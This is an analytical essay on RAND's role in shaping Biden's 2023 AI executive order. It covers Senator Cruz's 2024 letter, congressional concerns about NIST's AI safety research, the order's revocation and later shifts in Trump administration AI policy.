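The best evidence for Cruz's argument is the shared figure of 10²⁶ operations. Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system yet made, so it was chosen with future models in mind. Two groups working separately could have settled on the same round number, but it is more likely that RAND and the White House had already shared the figure. The match doesn't show which of them gave it to the other. If Alstott was helping with the draft in September, his testimony may have repeated what the White House had already decided.

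### Who else had proposed these measures

Several of the ideas in Biden's order were older than RAND's centers for frontier AI. The cloud provisions extended Executive Order 13984, which President Trump had signed on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. The framework for DNA screening in Biden's order was to incorporate existing government guidance. And in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly asked the Senate to require licenses for the most powerful models, a stricter measure than anything in section 4 of the order.

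RAND also gave public advice that year before the order. In March, Matheny (2023) gave a Senate committee eight proposals in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*. He suggested treating the computers used for AI as critical infrastructure and considering rules to track where the hardware goes and how it is used. He also proposed a regulatory framework for AI, watermarks to detect generated text and deepfakes, and more money for biodefense. Most of the proposals are only a sentence or two long, and some use cautious wording such as "consider creating".

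The proposals became more precise during the year. In April Matheny suggested that owners report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. He appeared before the House Science Committee on 22 June, and Alstott wrote that his own September testimony built on what Matheny had told Congress. By then the suggested threshold had risen to 10,000 chips. The order's threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, so it affected far fewer companies. RAND's advice may have influenced the White House, but officials evidently did not adopt it unchanged.

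### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six members of the House Science Committee made a separate complaint in a letter to the director of NIST, which the order required to develop guidelines for testing AI. The signers were the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and two more members of each party. They were concerned about NIST's new AI Safety Institute, which planned to pay outside organizations for research.

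The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) reports that the committee leaders described findings in AI safety research as "often self-referential" and lacking the quality that comes from revision after expert criticism. They also saw serious disagreement in the field about its scope and definitions. They asked NIST to hold recipients of its funding to the same standards as other federally funded scientists, and requested a briefing. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* adds that they wanted NIST to avoid research that uses invalid evaluation methods or is shielded by corporate secrecy.

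DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* notes that the letter doesn't name RAND, but the letter refers to RAND's interim report of October 2023 on chatbots and biological attacks. DailyAI links the letter to the news about RAND and the executive order, though a direct connection is unlikely because the letter came a day or two before Politico's article. Lucas and Lofgren also knew RAND's views first-hand, since according to the hearing record they had led the June hearing where Matheny testified.

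The criticism of the interim report was partly fair, because the report did not yet compare chatbots with the internet. More peer review could not have filled that gap. Alstott's Senate testimony had a more serious version of the same problem. He said that existing models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics", but cited no study. His claim was much firmer than RAND's evidence at the time, and the full experiment four months later did not support it, though it could not disprove it.

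Speaking to VentureBeat that month, Nevo defended RAND's practice of advising policymakers but did not address scientific quality. The January report was a better answer because it made the missing comparison. RAND had planned that work before the lawmakers wrote, but it was closer to the kind of research they were asking for.

### Cruz's letter of September 2024

Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee when he wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He argued that the order would let the government control what AI systems tell Americans, and that RAND had helped with earlier efforts to censor social media. He gave RAND two weeks to respond. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) counts five questions, including these:

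- What exactly was RAND's role in the drafting?
- Which RAND staff had worked on the order or advised the government about it, and which had been paid by other organizations?
- What federal grants and contracts had RAND received for work on AI or misinformation?
- What relevant meetings had RAND held?

The questions about drafting and outside pay were reasonable, and clear answers would have settled much of the argument. Cruz was less careful with other claims. He described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Matheny had left nine months earlier. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies, although its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The order's reporting threshold was higher than the computing power used to train any model that existed when Biden signed it, but Cruz wrote that the order let officials monitor every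 company developing or even considering an AI model.

The order's text gives a little support to his fear of censorship. Its definition of red-teaming includes searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", which a government could interpret broadly. But until NIST issued its guidance, the tests that companies had to report were mainly about weapons, software flaws and self-replication, and none covered a model's political opinions.

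To support his claim that RAND had a role in censorship, Cruz cited two Department of Homeland Security contracts, from 2021 and 2022, for research related to misinformation. He also quoted an April 2024 RAND paper on generative AI that suggested requirements for basic content moderation. This evidence shows that RAND studied the subject and sometimes favored regulation, but not that it removed or suppressed anyone's speech. The same paper warned that a new president could overturn Biden's order, as happened nine months later, and advised Congress to consider permanent laws.

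RAND does not appear to have published a reply to Cruz, though it may have answered privately. Cruz could not force it to respond because he was in the minority. RAND would have done better to publicly answer the questions about drafting, since its silence left Politico's article and Cruz's version of it as the fullest accounts.

### Technical help or a donor's agenda

Nevo defended RAND's role as normal. He told VentureBeat that RAND has provided analysis to policymakers for decades, and said, "It is literally what we do." An official choosing a computing threshold needs help from someone who understands how companies train models, and few such people worked in government in 2023. The alternative was often to ask the companies themselves. Matheny and Alstott had also made their main recommendations in public hearings, where anyone could read and oppose them. Biden's staff controlled the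 order, and RAND had no power to adopt any part of it.

Critics say private donors can influence the law without a vote by funding the people who advise officials. Lazzaro (2023) describes an earlier Politico report, published about two weeks before the order, which found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Cruz added that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed some of these fellows, including at RAND. An official might therefore hear the same view from an office fellow, a think tank expert and a congressional witness, and take it for a consensus even though one donor had supported all three.

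This argument does not depend on anyone at Open Philanthropy having seen a draft. Groups worried about biased hiring software or surveillance also wanted duties for AI companies, but if they had less money for technical staff, they were less likely to be asked to write those duties. The order included many of their concerns, but mostly as instructions to federal agencies, while the reporting rules in section 4 placed duties directly on developers.

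The public evidence supports a limited version of the critics' case. RAND staff wrote some of the material behind section 4, and philanthropic gifts probably made RAND's AI group large enough to be useful. Nothing published so far shows that a donor requested a provision or that officials adopted one they did not want. The order's resemblance to Alstott's testimony adds little evidence, because so many of the ideas were already circulating.

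RAND could resolve most of the remaining uncertainty by releasing the drafts it sent to the White House and saying whether a government contract or a gift paid for the staff's time. This would do little harm now that the order is no longer in force. Routinely disclosing such drafts after publication would also help in future cases, because readers cannot judge private advice as they can a published report.

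### What happened to the order's provisions

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the order's instructions to agencies but did not automatically cancel what they had already done. Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order.

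The reporting rules were in a weak position because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation in September 2024 but had not finalized it. DNA screening had more support. In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 framework, so he kept its aim but rejected Biden's version.

In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that national security had too long been used to justify "censorship and regulations," a complaint much like Cruz's. Less than a year later the administration assigned the center to review new AI models.

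This was part of a broader change. In May 2026, Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had opposed. The following month, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.

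On this point Trump's order is closer to Alstott's 2023 testimony than Biden's was. Biden's order made companies report their own tests, whereas Alstott wanted someone else to examine a model before its release. Trump's order requests such an examination but doesn't require it, and Alstott had called for the power to hold back an unsafe model. Still, an administration this hostile to Biden's policy arrived at an idea similar to Alstott's, so a rule's resemblance to someone's proposal is poor evidence that they wrote the rule.

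### Criticism and access since 2025

Criticism has continued, though much of it is now about the people and donors around RAND. In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* described records of Matheny's time in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022. He had recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET, Matheny's former think tank at Georgetown, to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university, under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits.

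The Examiner presents this as a possible conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding at the time, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which later supported the chip export controls that Buchanan helped design. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner concedes that such ties don't mean donors dictated anyone's views.

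These records cover Matheny's work before he joined RAND, so they are not evidence about the 2023 order. They do show that people from one small network were hiring and advising one another, as critics object, before RAND had any centers for frontier AI.

By September 2026 the administration was attacking effective altruism by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Forlini describes the attacks as a way to discredit concerns about AI before they lead to laws. RAND has reason to pay attention because Open Philanthropy has ties to the movement and because Michael's part of the Pentagon includes the CDAO, a recent RAND client.

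RAND has nevertheless kept its access to government. In July 2026, its National Defense Research Institute won a $452.5 million task order for research, modeling and war games to support the Pentagon's policy and planning, according to *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026). That is almost two and a half times what RAND received from all its defense and national security clients in fiscal year 2025, though the work may be spread over several years. The underlying contract could eventually be worth $985.6 million.

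The award is for defense research in general, so it is weak evidence of how officials regard RAND's work on AI risk. The NIST workshop that same month is better evidence, since a RAND researcher presented a proposed security standard for AI data centers there. Lawmakers had warned NIST in 2023 to be careful about whose AI safety research it relied on.
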